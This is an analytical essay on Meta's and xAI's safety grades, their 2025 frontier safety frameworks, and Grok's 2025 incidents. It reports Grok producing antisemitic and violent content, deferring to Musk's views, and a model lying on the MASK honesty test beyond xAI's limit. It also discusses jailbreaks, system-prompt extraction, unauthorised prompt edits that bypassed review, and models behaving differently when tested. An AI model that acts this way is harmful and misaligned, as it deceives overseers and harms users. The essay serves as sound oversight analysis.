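In October 2024, SaferAI scored six companies from 0 to 5 on how they identified risks, set limits on them and reduced them. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.2, and xAI lowest, with 0. Campos told Chow that xAI had barely published anything about risk management, and hoped it would publish more within six months. SaferAI also rated Meta and the French company Mistral "very weak". Chow's article doesn't give Meta's score or the reasons for it, but Semafor reported that Google DeepMind scored twice as high as Meta.

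LeCun's remarks cannot explain Meta's place near the bottom, because SaferAI did not score what leaders said about AI risk. The lack of a stated risk limit almost certainly counted against Meta, though *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* names this as the most common failing across all companies. Open weights may also have counted against Meta, because SaferAI looked for measures to contain a model.

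In December, the Future of Life Institute gave Meta an F and xAI a D-. It published the average score for each domain, so readers can estimate which domains lowered each company's grade most. By comparison, OpenAI had published a framework, kept its leading models closed and acknowledged extreme risks, but like Meta it had opposed SB 1047 and lost a grade step for not engaging with the survey.

| Domain | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
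|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 2.10 | 1.50 | 0 |
| Current harms | 1.68 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| Safety frameworks | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Existential safety | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.43 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Transparency and communication | 0.88 | 0 | 2.23 |
| Average | 1.32 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

### What cost each company its points

Meta scored 0.65 points below OpenAI overall. The six domains count equally, so a gap of 0.60 in one domain adds 0.10 to the overall gap. About 0.22 of Meta's gap, or a third, came from safety frameworks and existential safety, where Meta had published neither a framework nor a strategy. Another 0.10 came from risk assessment, where reviewers credited Meta's tests but noted that it had not examined autonomy, scheming or persuasion.

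Open weights probably lowered Meta's score by around 0.1 points. Reviewers criticised them under current harms, because malicious users can remove the safeguards, and under governance, because the releases had enabled misuse. Meta's deficit in current harms lowered its overall score by 0.08 points. Openness may account for most of that, because Llama 3.1 with its safeguards in place did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o. It refused slightly fewer harmful requests on one benchmark (59% against 63%) but was much better at resisting attempts to get around its refusals, with 10 violations against 67 in one test. The deficit in governance lowered the overall score by another 0.1 points, but the reviewers' main complaint in that category was that Meta's corporate structure did not prioritise safety. If openness fully explained both deficits, it would have lowered Meta's score by just under 0.2 points.

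Leaders' statements and lobbying lowered Meta's score by about 0.15 points, through the zero for transparency and communication. The Future of Life Institute described an F in this domain in terms of blocking regulation and disparaging concerns about catastrophe, and the reviewers said that the leadership's dismissals had notably affected Meta's grade. The zero had little to do with how much Meta disclosed. On Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which the reviewers also had, Meta met 60 of 100 criteria, more than Anthropic (51), OpenAI (49) or Google (47).

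Missing documents lowered xAI's score far more. Risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety together put it 0.54 points behind OpenAI, mostly because it had published no risk assessment. Weaker scores for current harms and governance widened the gap by another 0.26. The reviewers' criticisms of xAI don't mention open weights. Musk's support for SB 1047, his public warnings and the completed survey helped xAI get the highest communication score of the six companies, worth 0.23 points more than OpenAI's. Without the communication score, Meta would have averaged 0.80, a D-, and xAI 0.45, an F.

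The reviewers arguably graded both companies' frameworks too harshly. Under the institute's grading scale, a framework still in development could earn a D. Both companies had pledged to write one, and xAI had reported that it was doing so. A D would have added 0.11 to each company's overall score, enough to raise Meta's overall grade to a D- but not to change xAI's.

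## The first safety frameworks of Meta and xAI, February to December 2025

Meta met the Seoul deadline by publishing its first safety framework on 3 February 2025, and xAI published a draft a week later. Twenty companies had made the pledge, but by December 2025 METR could find frameworks from only twelve companies.

### The outcomes Meta set out to prevent

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) starts with six catastrophic outcomes and works backwards to the abilities a model would need to help cause them. Three of the outcomes are cyberattacks or fraud: a fully automated break-in at a well-defended company, automated discovery and use of serious software flaws before defenders can fix them, and scams that do widespread economic damage. The other three are the spread of known chemical and biological weapons to people with little or moderate skill, the spread of more destructive biological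 weapons to skilled groups, and the development of new ones.

For each outcome, Meta gives at least one threat scenario describing how someone might bring it about. In the fraud scenario, a model runs a long confidence scam from the first friendly message to the transfer of the money, for much less than criminals would pay for the same service on the black market. In one of the weapons scenarios, small groups with limited skill learn to carry out complex laboratory procedures reliably. Meta then lists examples of the "enabling capabilities" a model would need, such as PhD-level knowledge of the relevant speciality and the ability to explain it to non-experts.

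Other developers mostly set thresholds for capabilities. Meta set its thresholds for outcomes because the same capability can do good or harm. For example, a model that can explain how viruses spread can help with a vaccine or a weapon. *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the same reason for this approach. Meta also expected its list of outcomes to last longer than a list of capabilities, since the technology changes faster than the disasters people want to avoid.

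The approach depends on which outcomes Meta lists. Meta included an outcome only if it was plausible, catastrophic, impossible with existing tools, and either immediate or irreversible. It left out loss of control, nuclear weapons, and radiological weapons without explaining which criteria they failed.

### Meta's tests, levels and decision-makers

Before training a model, Meta identifies existing models it expects to be comparable. During training, it tests for the enabling capabilities. If the model isn't good enough at them to carry out a scenario, training continues; otherwise, Meta tests whether the model could enable someone to carry the scenario out. It may also run uplift studies, which compare people using the model with people using only existing resources. Meta then assigns the model to one of three levels.

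| Level | What the model could do | What Meta must do |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Uniquely enable at least one threat scenario, with a risk that Meta cannot mitigate | Stop development and limit access to a small number of experts |
| High | Help significantly with a threat scenario, but not enable anyone to carry it out | Keep the model inside the company, limit access to a core research team, and reduce the risk to moderate |
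| Moderate | Give no significant help with a threat scenario | Meta may release it, with safeguards that depend on the test results and the type of release |

Meta had now named a result that would make it withhold a model, but it still gave no numbers. It argued that the science of testing was too immature to supply them, so experts had to weigh the evidence case by case. Under the framework, senior decision-makers approve the final judgment on whether a model's help is "significant". A leadership team then approves the release or asks for more tests or safeguards. Meta doesn't identify the members of this team, mention the board of directors, or give anyone outside the company a veto.

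Meta can also change what counts as critical risk after a model has reached that level. If a model appears to uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, Meta pauses development and looks for barriers that would still prevent the catastrophe. For example, attackers might be able to design a pathogen but not produce enough of it. If Meta finds such a barrier, it adds a new scenario to the framework, tests the model again, and can lower its risk rating from critical to high. This is somewhat reasonable, because an attack fails if any essential step fails, but Meta alone decides whether the remaining barrier is strong enough.

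Meta was also inconsistent about which models the framework covers. In the introduction, it applies the framework to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, but in the glossary only to models that exceed them. Under the glossary's definition, the framework would not cover a new Llama model that only matched the most advanced ones.

### How a dangerous model could pass the uniqueness test

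Under Meta's definition, a model "uniquely" enables a threat scenario if the scenario would not occur without that particular model. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* asks what happens if another model, or a small group of human experts, could provide the same help.

Suppose a rival's model can already guide moderately skilled people through making a known biological weapon, and Meta's next model can do the same. Meta's model is not critical, because the attack could happen without it. It isn't high-risk either, because a high-risk model helps with a scenario without enabling anyone to carry it out, and this one does enable them.

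An uplift study might miss the problem. Meta defines the comparison group as people with existing resources, including existing AI models. If that group uses the rival's model, it will do about as well as the group using Meta's. The study will then show little uplift, and Meta could rate its model as moderate risk and publish the weights.

Meta could defend this result with the marginal-risk argument if the rival's model is open and equally good. The defence is much weaker if the rival's model is closed, because an attacker may get help from it only occasionally, whereas Meta's open model would give the same help permanently. Meta could avoid this mistake by giving the comparison group only the help that an attacker could really obtain, but it didn't commit to doing so.

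If two developers both had models capable of enabling the attack, each could excuse its own model by correctly saying that the attack would be possible without it. Stelling and colleagues found related provisions at other companies. Anthropic, for example, reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards. The argument for such provisions is that a company bound by a fixed standard could fall behind less careful rivals. In its next framework, Meta instead asked whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, a standard that is harder to avoid by pointing to another company's model.

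The Center for AI Policy also objects that a model must have all of the enabling capabilities before it reaches a threshold, so a model that helps with a single important step would not reach one. This is only partly right, because Meta's high level is meant for models that help a great deal with key tasks but not enough for an attacker to carry out the whole attack. The weakness is that Meta first checks for the whole set of capabilities and promises closer testing only for models that have them. If a model is outstanding at one step and poor at the rest, Meta can choose whether to run an uplift study.

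### xAI's draft and the missed deadline

The draft *Risk Management Framework* that xAI (2025) posted on 10 February was much less complete. In a copy dated ten days later, xAI (2025) wrote that it expected the policy to apply to future models "not currently in development", so the policy did not cover any version of Grok that people were using or that xAI was building.

xAI did cover loss of control, which Meta had left out, as well as malicious use. It paid particular attention to misuse that could kill more than a hundred people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also listed tests it might use, but the limits were placeholders. For a test of practical virology, for instance, it wrote "X%" and suggested 15% as an example. It noted that expert virologists averaged 22.1% on this test and that the best AI model of January 2025 scored 35.4%.

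The limit was so far below what models could already do that it makes sense only if xAI meant the score with safeguards switched on, when the model would refuse most of the questions. xAI did write that its safeguards would be adequate only if Grok's scores stayed within the limits. But a low score with safeguards on would show only that Grok refused the test questions, not how hard it would be for a determined user to get the answers anyway.

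To assess the risk of losing control of a model, xAI proposed a test of honesty and several measures of the model's values, such as whether it seeks power and whether it accepts changes to its values. xAI conceded that its plans in this area were "not yet fully developed". The draft thus had no settled limits and no policy for existing models.

But some of the draft's promises were firm. Qualified outside testers would attack Grok's safeguards. xAI intended to have a named risk owner for each of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. It would notify law enforcement immediately if it learned of an imminent threat of serious harm.

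xAI said it planned to publish an updated version within three months, which meant by 10 May. It missed that date by more than three months, and until the final version came out on 20 August, it had no framework in force for any of its models.

### What changed in xAI's final version

The framework that xAI (2025) published in August applied to its current models and was more specific about biological and chemical weapons. xAI had worked with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the research institute RAND and others to identify five critical steps at which its models should withhold help. They include planning an attack, getting around controls on the sale of equipment, and carrying out certain experiments on pathogens. AI-powered filters scan users' conversations for these topics and block the answers. Stelling and colleagues considered this the best account in any company's published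 framework of how a model might contribute to a catastrophe.

The filters did not cover cyberattacks. xAI relied on Grok's ordinary refusals for those because outside testers had found its models less capable than a human professional. It set no test or limit for nuclear and radiological weapons, reasoning that its models had probably not learned any secret information and that governments guard the materials closely.

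At the same time, xAI weakened several of its promises. Stelling and colleagues traced the changes:

- xAI dropped the commitment to have outside testers attack Grok's safeguards. It now said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted copies of its publications.
- It no longer promised to notify law enforcement immediately of an imminent threat. It "may" do so if it decides that this is warranted.
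- It changed "would" to "may" throughout its emergency plan, including the step of shutting down a system that was making a catastrophe more likely.

xAI published no explanation for these changes. As Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, a company can weaken its public wording without changing what it does internally. But outsiders can hold xAI only to the wording, and by August it had promised to do very little in an emergency.

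In both versions, xAI also allowed for cases in which the benefits of releasing a model outweigh the risk found in testing. Its example is a model that would help cyber defenders more than attackers. Such cases may well exist, but xAI didn't specify who would weigh the benefits against the risk or what evidence they would need. The February draft had at least tied the adequacy of safeguards to the test limits. In August xAI dropped that sentence and wrote that the need for some safeguards "may depend" on test results.

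### The limit on restricted requests

xAI set two numerical limits in August. One of them concerns biology and chemistry. With SecureBio, xAI had put together a private set of harmless and restricted questions, and it would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 of the restricted ones.

The answer rate measures the model's safeguards, not how much dangerous information it contains. A model that can explain how to make a weapon passes if it nearly always refuses to. This is a sensible measure for a company that has accepted that its model contains such information, but it is hard to estimate a persistent attacker's chance of success from an average over a fixed list of questions.

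Suppose each new wording of a question has an independent 5% chance of getting an answer. The chance of at least one answer in n attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64% after 20 attempts and 92% after 50. Real attempts aren't independent, which can help or hurt the attacker. Some questions may never get an answer. But if an attacker finds a universal jailbreak, a wording that defeats the safeguards on any question, it will keep working until xAI notices.

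This last possibility is one of Stein-Perlman's main concerns in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025). The post calls the limit a step in the right direction, but an ineffective one. xAI didn't specify whether the answer rate must stay below one in 20 when users try jailbreaks, and it had no apparent plan for finding and responding to new ones. Stein-Perlman wanted skilled testers to attack the safeguards directly, which xAI had promised in February.

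Some evidence suggests that xAI's own measurements were too favourable. xAI reported that Grok 4 answered 0% or 1% of harmful queries, even with jailbreaks. After xAI published that result, Stein-Perlman asked Grok 4 in plain words for detailed instructions for making the nerve agent sarin, and the model complied. About a week later it refused. One successful request is weak evidence of the overall rate, but this was a direct question about one of the best-known chemical weapons. Stein-Perlman suspected that xAI's test questions were unrealistic, perhaps because they openly expressed harmful intent.

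### The limit on dishonesty

xAI's other limit was meant for loss of control. It would deploy a model only if the model lied in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a public test of honesty. Half was also the figure that xAI had given as an example in its February draft, and it never explained why it chose that figure.

MASK measures whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. The tester asks a neutral question to find out what the model believes, then asks again in a setting that gives it a reason to lie. In an example that Stein-Perlman quotes, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model says yes to the tourist but no to the neutral question, it has lied.

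A model could lie in 49% of cases and pass. It wouldn't have to answer honestly in the other 51%, because evasions and refusals don't count as lies. Grok 2, for example, lied in 63% of cases, was honest in 14%, and evaded the question or gave some other kind of answer in 23%.

Stein-Perlman's main objection is that MASK has almost nothing to do with loss of control. It measures how readily a model lies when a user or operator pushes it towards a conclusion. The worry about loss of control is that a model might pursue its own goals, and such a model would have good reason to behave honestly in a test so that the company would deploy it. Stein-Perlman adds that an honest model can still have harmful goals, and that a low score would mean less once xAI had trained its models to achieve it.

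The objection holds for passing results, since xAI conceded in the same framework that a model may change its behaviour if it recognises that it is being tested. A failure on MASK is somewhat more informative, because people who supervise an AI agent rely partly on its account of what it has done. But failures are ambiguous too. The zoo's assistant lies because its operator has told it to promote the zoo, and xAI regards obeying a hierarchy of instructions as a sign that a model is controllable. A more obedient Grok could therefore do worse on xAI's only numerical test for loss of control.

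xAI lacked a good test for this danger. Stein-Perlman believes that no benchmark can give much evidence that the danger is absent, but there were other approaches. Google DeepMind planned to limit what a misaligned model could do, and Anthropic seemed to rely mainly on audits that look for hidden goals. xAI was not unusual in having weak measures against loss of control. Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve companies a median score of 6% for such measures, and Meta had not included the risk in its framework at all.

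Stein-Perlman also doubted xAI's claim that its security could stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models, noting that on the day xAI made this claim, the press reported that the company had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations. That was a serious breach of privacy, but it is weak evidence of how well xAI protected its model weights. Better evidence came the following week, when Musk said that an engineer had taken the company's entire code repository. An outside group could bribe or threaten an employee with such access. xAI had not replied when Stein-Perlman reposted *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* a week later.

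### The first breach

xAI exceeded its dishonesty limit within about a week of publishing it. It released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming, and reported in the model's safety report that it had lied in 71.9% of cases on MASK. xAI didn't acknowledge that this was over the limit. It argued that the model was less capable of causing harm than Grok 4, and that people would use it for programming and not as a general assistant.

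The argument about capability has some merit, because a weak model can't do much damage even if it is misaligned. The argument about programming is much less convincing. Programming agents write and run code with little supervision, so whether they report their actions honestly matters a great deal.

Just after California's governor signed SB 53, which requires companies to follow their own frameworks, The Information reported that xAI had violated its policy with the release. Stein-Perlman told The Information that xAI was "trying to do so quietly". Stein-Perlman had also argued that xAI stated the limit without exceptions. The sentence containing the limit has none, but xAI could have cited a separate provision for releases whose benefits outweigh the risk. It didn't invoke that provision or publish a comparison of benefits and risks. If it had, outsiders could hardly have shown that it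 broke the policy, which is a good reason to doubt that the limit would restrain xAI when it mattered. At the end of December 2025, xAI (2025) replaced the policy with a new framework.

### How SaferAI scored the two frameworks

SaferAI's study of December 2025 applied its 65 weighted criteria to Meta's February framework and xAI's August version.

| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
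|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best provisions combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

Meta scored above the median overall, and xAI scored two points below it. Both scored above the median for identifying and analysing risks, and Meta came within a point of OpenAI's top score for analysis. But both scored below the median for treating risks, which includes committing to safeguards, and for governance, which includes putting someone in charge.

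Risk treatment accounts for about 70% of the gap between the two companies. If xAI had matched the median score in that category, with no other changes, it would have scored 20% overall, the same as Google DeepMind. xAI scored so badly on risk treatment because SaferAI found almost nothing about how often it would test its models, how hard the testers would try to bring out dangerous abilities, or how it would check that its safeguards still worked.

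xAI wrote that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Stelling and colleagues gave this 0% as a description of security measures because xAI named none. Meta promised that only "a core research team" would have access to a high-risk model, with protections against hacking. This earned 75% as a statement of how secure the model should be, but only 10% as an account of how Meta would achieve that security.

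Meta also received 75%, the highest mark of any company, for specifying the outcomes it would not accept. But it got 10% for its promise to reduce risk to "moderate levels", because it never defined what level of safeguards would be enough. Its commitment to stop development at the critical level earned only 50%, partly because Meta, which intended to keep publishing model weights, had no plan for withdrawing a model after release.

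xAI's two numerical limits did not help it much. Stelling and colleagues praised their clarity but gave them 25% as descriptions of when a risk becomes serious and 10% as quantitative thresholds, since xAI hadn't explained how either number related to the harm it wanted to prevent. For numerical targets for safeguards, they gave xAI nothing. This seems too harsh. Their own example of such a target is a minimum refusal rate, and a limit on how many restricted questions a model may answer is very similar. The decision made little difference, however. Under SaferAI's weights, even full marks on that criterion would have added less than one point to xAI's total.

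The scoring was generous to xAI in other places. xAI received 50% for the tone set by its leaders, partly for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security", and 50% for its risk culture, for a possible survey of employees' views on the future of AI. Its 75% for promising to protect employees who report problems was better justified. These three marks make up the culture criteria, which count for a tenth of the governance score but supplied more than a third of xAI's governance points. Without them, xAI would have scored below Meta on governance.

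Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind is too small to mean much, because each mark depends so much on judgment. Google DeepMind had also revised its framework during the study and lost points for vaguer commitments.

In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded xAI's framework at least as high as Meta's, although they worked from SaferAI's evidence. By July 2026, after both companies had published new versions, Meta's had the higher grade.

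## Grok's failures and a model released without a safety report, February to August 2025

Between February and July 2025, when xAI had only a draft framework, it had to explain Grok's behaviour publicly three times. Each time it blamed the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before any user message. A company can change these instructions in minutes without retraining the model, so a mistake in them takes effect immediately.

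### Two unauthorised changes

Soon after xAI released Grok 3 in February, users got it to name Musk and Donald Trump as people who deserved the death penalty. xAI added a line to the system prompt to stop this, according to *MechaHitler*, a video by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that reconstructs the July incident. Two days later the prompt also contained a new instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation.

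eWeek reported that a user found the second line by asking Grok who spread the most disinformation on X, Musk's social network, and telling it to print its instructions. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's co-founder and head of engineering, confirmed the change on 23 February, the day that The Decoder (2025) first covered users' complaints. He said that an employee had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", Fortune (2025) reported, and that xAI had reversed it once users pointed it out. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. xAI deserves some credit for letting users see the prompt, which is how they caught the change. But one employee had been able to change what Grok told the public about the company's owner without needing anyone's approval.

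The second incident began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, when someone changed the prompt for the @grok account, which replies publicly when a user tags it in a post on X. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim about the killing of white people there, when users asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects. This went on for several hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

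xAI gave its explanation the following night. Gizmodo quotes it as blaming "an unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. By May xAI did have a review process for such changes, but an employee had got around it, as BetaNews' *Elon Musk's xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* reported. xAI didn't disclose what had happened to the people responsible, Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted. That week Grok also questioned the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) could not get a clear answer on whether the same change had caused this.

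xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the bot around the clock.

The first change protected Musk's reputation, and the second promoted a subject he had been urging people to discuss. This doesn't show that he ordered either of them, and the May change was so clumsy that it mostly discredited the claim it was meant to spread. But because both changes suited him, outsiders were reluctant to take the next explanation on trust.

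### The posts of 8 July

Over the July 4 weekend, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Fortune (2025) reported that the new published prompt instructed Grok to assume that subjective views in the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that it could support. In *No, Grok, No*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a user who noticed that xAI had also removed warnings about relying on X posts and web search results. Grok's replies became more partisan. One reply claimed that electing more Democrats would be harmful, citing the conservative Heritage Foundation, and another claimed that Jewish executives in Hollywood were promoting subversive themes.

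At about 11 p.m. Pacific on 7 July, xAI updated some of the software that prepares requests before they reach the model. The update unintentionally reactivated old code that added retired instructions to Grok's prompt. xAI did not disclose who made the update or whether anyone reviewed it. Its statement, which the Dutch page *Groks instructies* reproduces in full, lists the instructions. They described Grok as "maximally based", slang for bluntly opinionated, and told it to be very sceptical of mainstream authority and to leave out links and citations.

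xAI's staff later removed instructions in a series of experiments to see which ones had caused the trouble. They blamed three lines:

- Grok should tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct.
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply just like a human, keep the exchange engaging, and not repeat information already in the post.

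xAI found that these lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values. They also made it follow the earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused. The third line may have made this worse, because a bot that has to match a hateful post without repeating it must add something hateful of its own. Grok's reply then became part of the thread, and the next user could push it further.

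80,000 Hours suggests a second feedback loop. Users were sharing screenshots of Grok's worst replies on X, and Grok could search X for current posts, so it may have picked up its new persona from posts about itself. This is plausible, but outsiders don't know enough about how the bot works to confirm it.

Users in Poland noticed the change first, because the update went live at about 8 a.m. their time. Grok was abusing Polish politicians in obscene language. At about 8 a.m. Pacific time, a troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg and a stolen photograph posted a message celebrating the deaths of white children. When a user tagged Grok, it responded to the surname with "every damn time", then claimed that people with such Jewish names often spread extreme left-wing hatred. Other users began prompting Grok to see what else it would write. It recommended Hitler as the historical figure best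 suited to deal with the problem, and called itself MechaHitler, a name from a video game. It also wrote violent sexual fantasies about Will Stancil, a left-wing commentator, and suggested how someone might break into his home.

xAI disabled the bot's text replies at 3:13 p.m., some 16 hours after the update and seven hours after the Steinberg exchange. The promised monitoring had not caught the problem overnight. xAI's staff first saw the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and still didn't know what had caused them when they switched the bot off.

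The Decoder reported that xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt that night. On 12 July, xAI blamed the retired instructions instead. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out that those instructions had not been in the prompts xAI published on GitHub, so anyone relying on that page would have been misled about what Grok had been told on 8 July.

xAI deleted the retired instructions, rewrote the software that had added them, and simulated the threads that had produced the worst replies to check that the problem was gone. It also promised more monitoring and more checks before future changes.

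### How good xAI's explanation is

xAI maintained that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Musk put some of the blame on users, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate.

There is some evidence for both claims. According to Mowshowitz and xAI, the version of Grok that people used privately seems to have behaved normally that day, which suggests that the public bot's settings mattered a great deal. Users could also try as often as they liked and share only the most shocking results. Mowshowitz adds that they could hide instructions in their posts that readers of a screenshot would not see. In at least one exchange, Grok praised Hitler and then, in reply to a follow-up question, called him a genocidal monster.

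But a few lines about tone don't seem enough to explain what Grok wrote. The programmer Ian Bicking, quoted by Willison, objected that a small change to the system prompt can't push other companies' models into Nazism. Mowshowitz was very confident that the published "politically incorrect" line would not have had this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and suspected that xAI had also changed the model's training. An expert interviewed for Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* also thought a change in training was more likely. There was some evidence that xAI had quietly given the bot a new reasoning model over the weekend. The remarks about Hollywood also seem to have come before the retired instructions took effect.

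A few hours after xAI turned the bot back on, Musk announced that he was giving up on fixing the problem through the system prompt. He had spent several hours on it and found it too hard to do without making Grok left-wing. This weakened the company's explanation, because deleting the instructions would have been enough if they had been the whole cause.

The retired instructions most likely triggered the behaviour, and the model's training was probably too weak to prevent it. Grok 3, at least, scored poorly on HarmBench, a test of whether models resist harmful requests. Its score of 0.45 was the lowest of six leading models in the evidence that the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers in June, compared with 0.66 for Meta's Llama 4 and 0.98 for OpenAI's o3.

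### Irreverence and the lack of testing

xAI chose to make Grok irreverent. Musk founded the company partly because he thought that other developers were training their models to be politically correct, and the retired instructions were xAI's own words, even if it had stopped using them. The partisan replies of early July may have been roughly what he wanted. The praise for Hitler almost certainly was not, since it embarrassed the company on the eve of its biggest product launch.

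Only the first of the three lines that xAI blamed concerned irreverence. The other two were instructions to match the user's tone and sound human, which any company might give a chatbot on social media. xAI singled out the instruction to match the tone as especially harmful. A bland, friendly bot with the same instruction could also have matched the tone of a hateful thread.

The testing failure is harder to excuse. xAI said in its statement that its standard procedure is to evaluate a new model on its own, then connect it to the @grok bot and test the whole system, including against the kinds of people who use X. It hasn't explained whether the update of 7 July skipped this procedure or the tests missed the problem. Its staff reproduced the problem within days by simulating threads from X, and they could have run similar simulations before the update went live.

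They also had good reason to expect that users would try to provoke the bot. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay less than 24 hours after release because users had baited it into praising Hitler, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

xAI did tighten its controls after each incident, but only enough to deal with the last one. In February an employee could change the prompt without approval. In May an employee evaded the approval process. In July the change was in the software that assembles the prompt, where a rule about reviewing edits to the prompt itself probably didn't apply. An organisation that tested the finished bot after every change, whatever the change was, would have been protected in all three cases.

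### Grok 4's release

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the posts, while the bot on X could reply only with images. At the launch Musk said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that even if it wasn't, he would like to be alive to see it. Judging by his posts, xAI had finished training the model only about a week earlier, which left little time for safety tests.

xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. It hadn't published one for Grok 3 either, although in Seoul it had promised to be open about its models' capabilities and risks. Nolan (2025) asked the company whether a report existed or would follow, and got no reply (*Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

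Two researchers at rival companies objected publicly. Boaz Barak of OpenAI pointed out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and even the Chinese company DeepSeek published safety reports, according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. He also criticised Grok's new companion mode, which he thought would worsen users' emotional dependence on chatbots. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless". He wanted to know which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards.

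Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, replied that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations, but he gave no results. His reply didn't answer Marks, because nobody outside xAI could judge the tests without the results.

Barak and Marks's central complaint was fair, because xAI had released its most powerful model with no safety report and no promise of one. But both men worked for competitors, and xAI compared slightly less badly with other companies than Barak suggested. The Future of Life Institute had found no safety tests in DeepSeek's report on its R1 model, and only minimal detail about dangerous capabilities in Meta's report on Llama 4. OpenAI and Google had also released models before their reports were ready.

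Users soon found behaviour that a report might have disclosed. When they asked Grok 4 for its opinion on a controversial subject, such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it sometimes searched for Musk's views first. xAI said the model reasoned that it had no opinions but, because xAI had made it, looked for what the company or Musk thought. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme. xAI again responded by changing the system prompt. Willison found that the main addition was an instruction to base answers on independent analysis.

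Microsoft, which sells access to Grok 4 through its Azure cloud service, ran its own tests of the model. Microsoft's *Grok 4* page warns customers that the model was "less aligned than other models" the company had evaluated and offered in the same way. Grok 4 had a higher risk of producing harmful content and scored lower on safety and resistance to jailbreaks.

### What the August safety report contained

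xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) appeared on 20 August, six weeks after the release and on the same day as the company's final framework. It has seven pages of text and gives results for two versions of the model, one for businesses that build on it and one for xAI's own apps. The results below are for the business version.

| What xAI tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Practical virology questions | 60% correct (human experts: 22.1%) |
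| Finding mistakes in biology protocols | 47% correct (human experts: 38.4%) |
| Solving hacking challenges without help | 43% solved |
| Harmful tasks for AI agents | 14% answered |
| Attempts to hijack the model through its tools | 2% succeeded |
| Lying under pressure (MASK) | 43% of cases |
| Political bias, from 0 (none) to 1 (significant) | 0.36 |

The consumer version scored even higher on virology, at 71%. xAI used only the questions without images, so the comparison with experts may not be exact, but the margin is very large. xAI removed the model's safeguards before testing for dangerous capabilities, which is good practice. It described biology as its area of highest concern and added filters for biological and chemical weapons. Grok 4's rate of lying was below 50%, the limit xAI set in its framework that day.

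These results make the missing report in July look worse. For six weeks the public could use a model that seemed to outperform expert virologists on practical virology, without knowing this or what xAI had done about it. xAI may have had its filters running from the first day, but the August report describes only the safeguards in place when xAI wrote it. Its test results are for the versions available to customers at that time, and it doesn't say when the tests were run. Marks's questions about what xAI knew before the release therefore remained unanswered.

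xAI left out other important things as well. It didn't test the @grok bot, the only version involved in the July posts, and didn't mention those posts, although it acknowledged that any bias in Grok could affect public debate on X. It cited outside tests to show that Grok 4 was worse at hacking than a human professional, but didn't name the testers. It also claimed that its safeguards sharply reduced lying and political bias, without giving the scores before it added them, so readers can't tell how much they helped.

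The most worrying part of the report is how much xAI relied on the system prompt. xAI describes instructions in the prompt as its main safeguard against lying, bias and manipulation, and says they also greatly reduce harmful answers. Grok 4 also had safety training, and filters for a few subjects such as weapons and self-harm, neither of which depends on the prompt. The instructions can be effective while the prompt is intact, but xAI had lost control of Grok's prompt three times in five months, and it did not explain in the report who could now change it or how staff would check each change.

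### The grades before and after

Almost none of this could have affected the July 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute stopped gathering evidence and sent reviewers their grading sheets on 24 June, two weeks before the antisemitic posts. Grading ended on 9 July, so a reviewer could have seen news of the posts before submitting a grade. The institute published the grades on 17 July with a note that they did not reflect Grok 4.

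The February and May incidents happened early enough to count in the index, but no indicator clearly covered them. The indicators for current harms covered benchmark scores, tampering, watermarks and privacy. The institute did not mention either incident in its published reasons for xAI's grades.

| Domain | Meta, July 2025 | xAI, July 2025 | xAI, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
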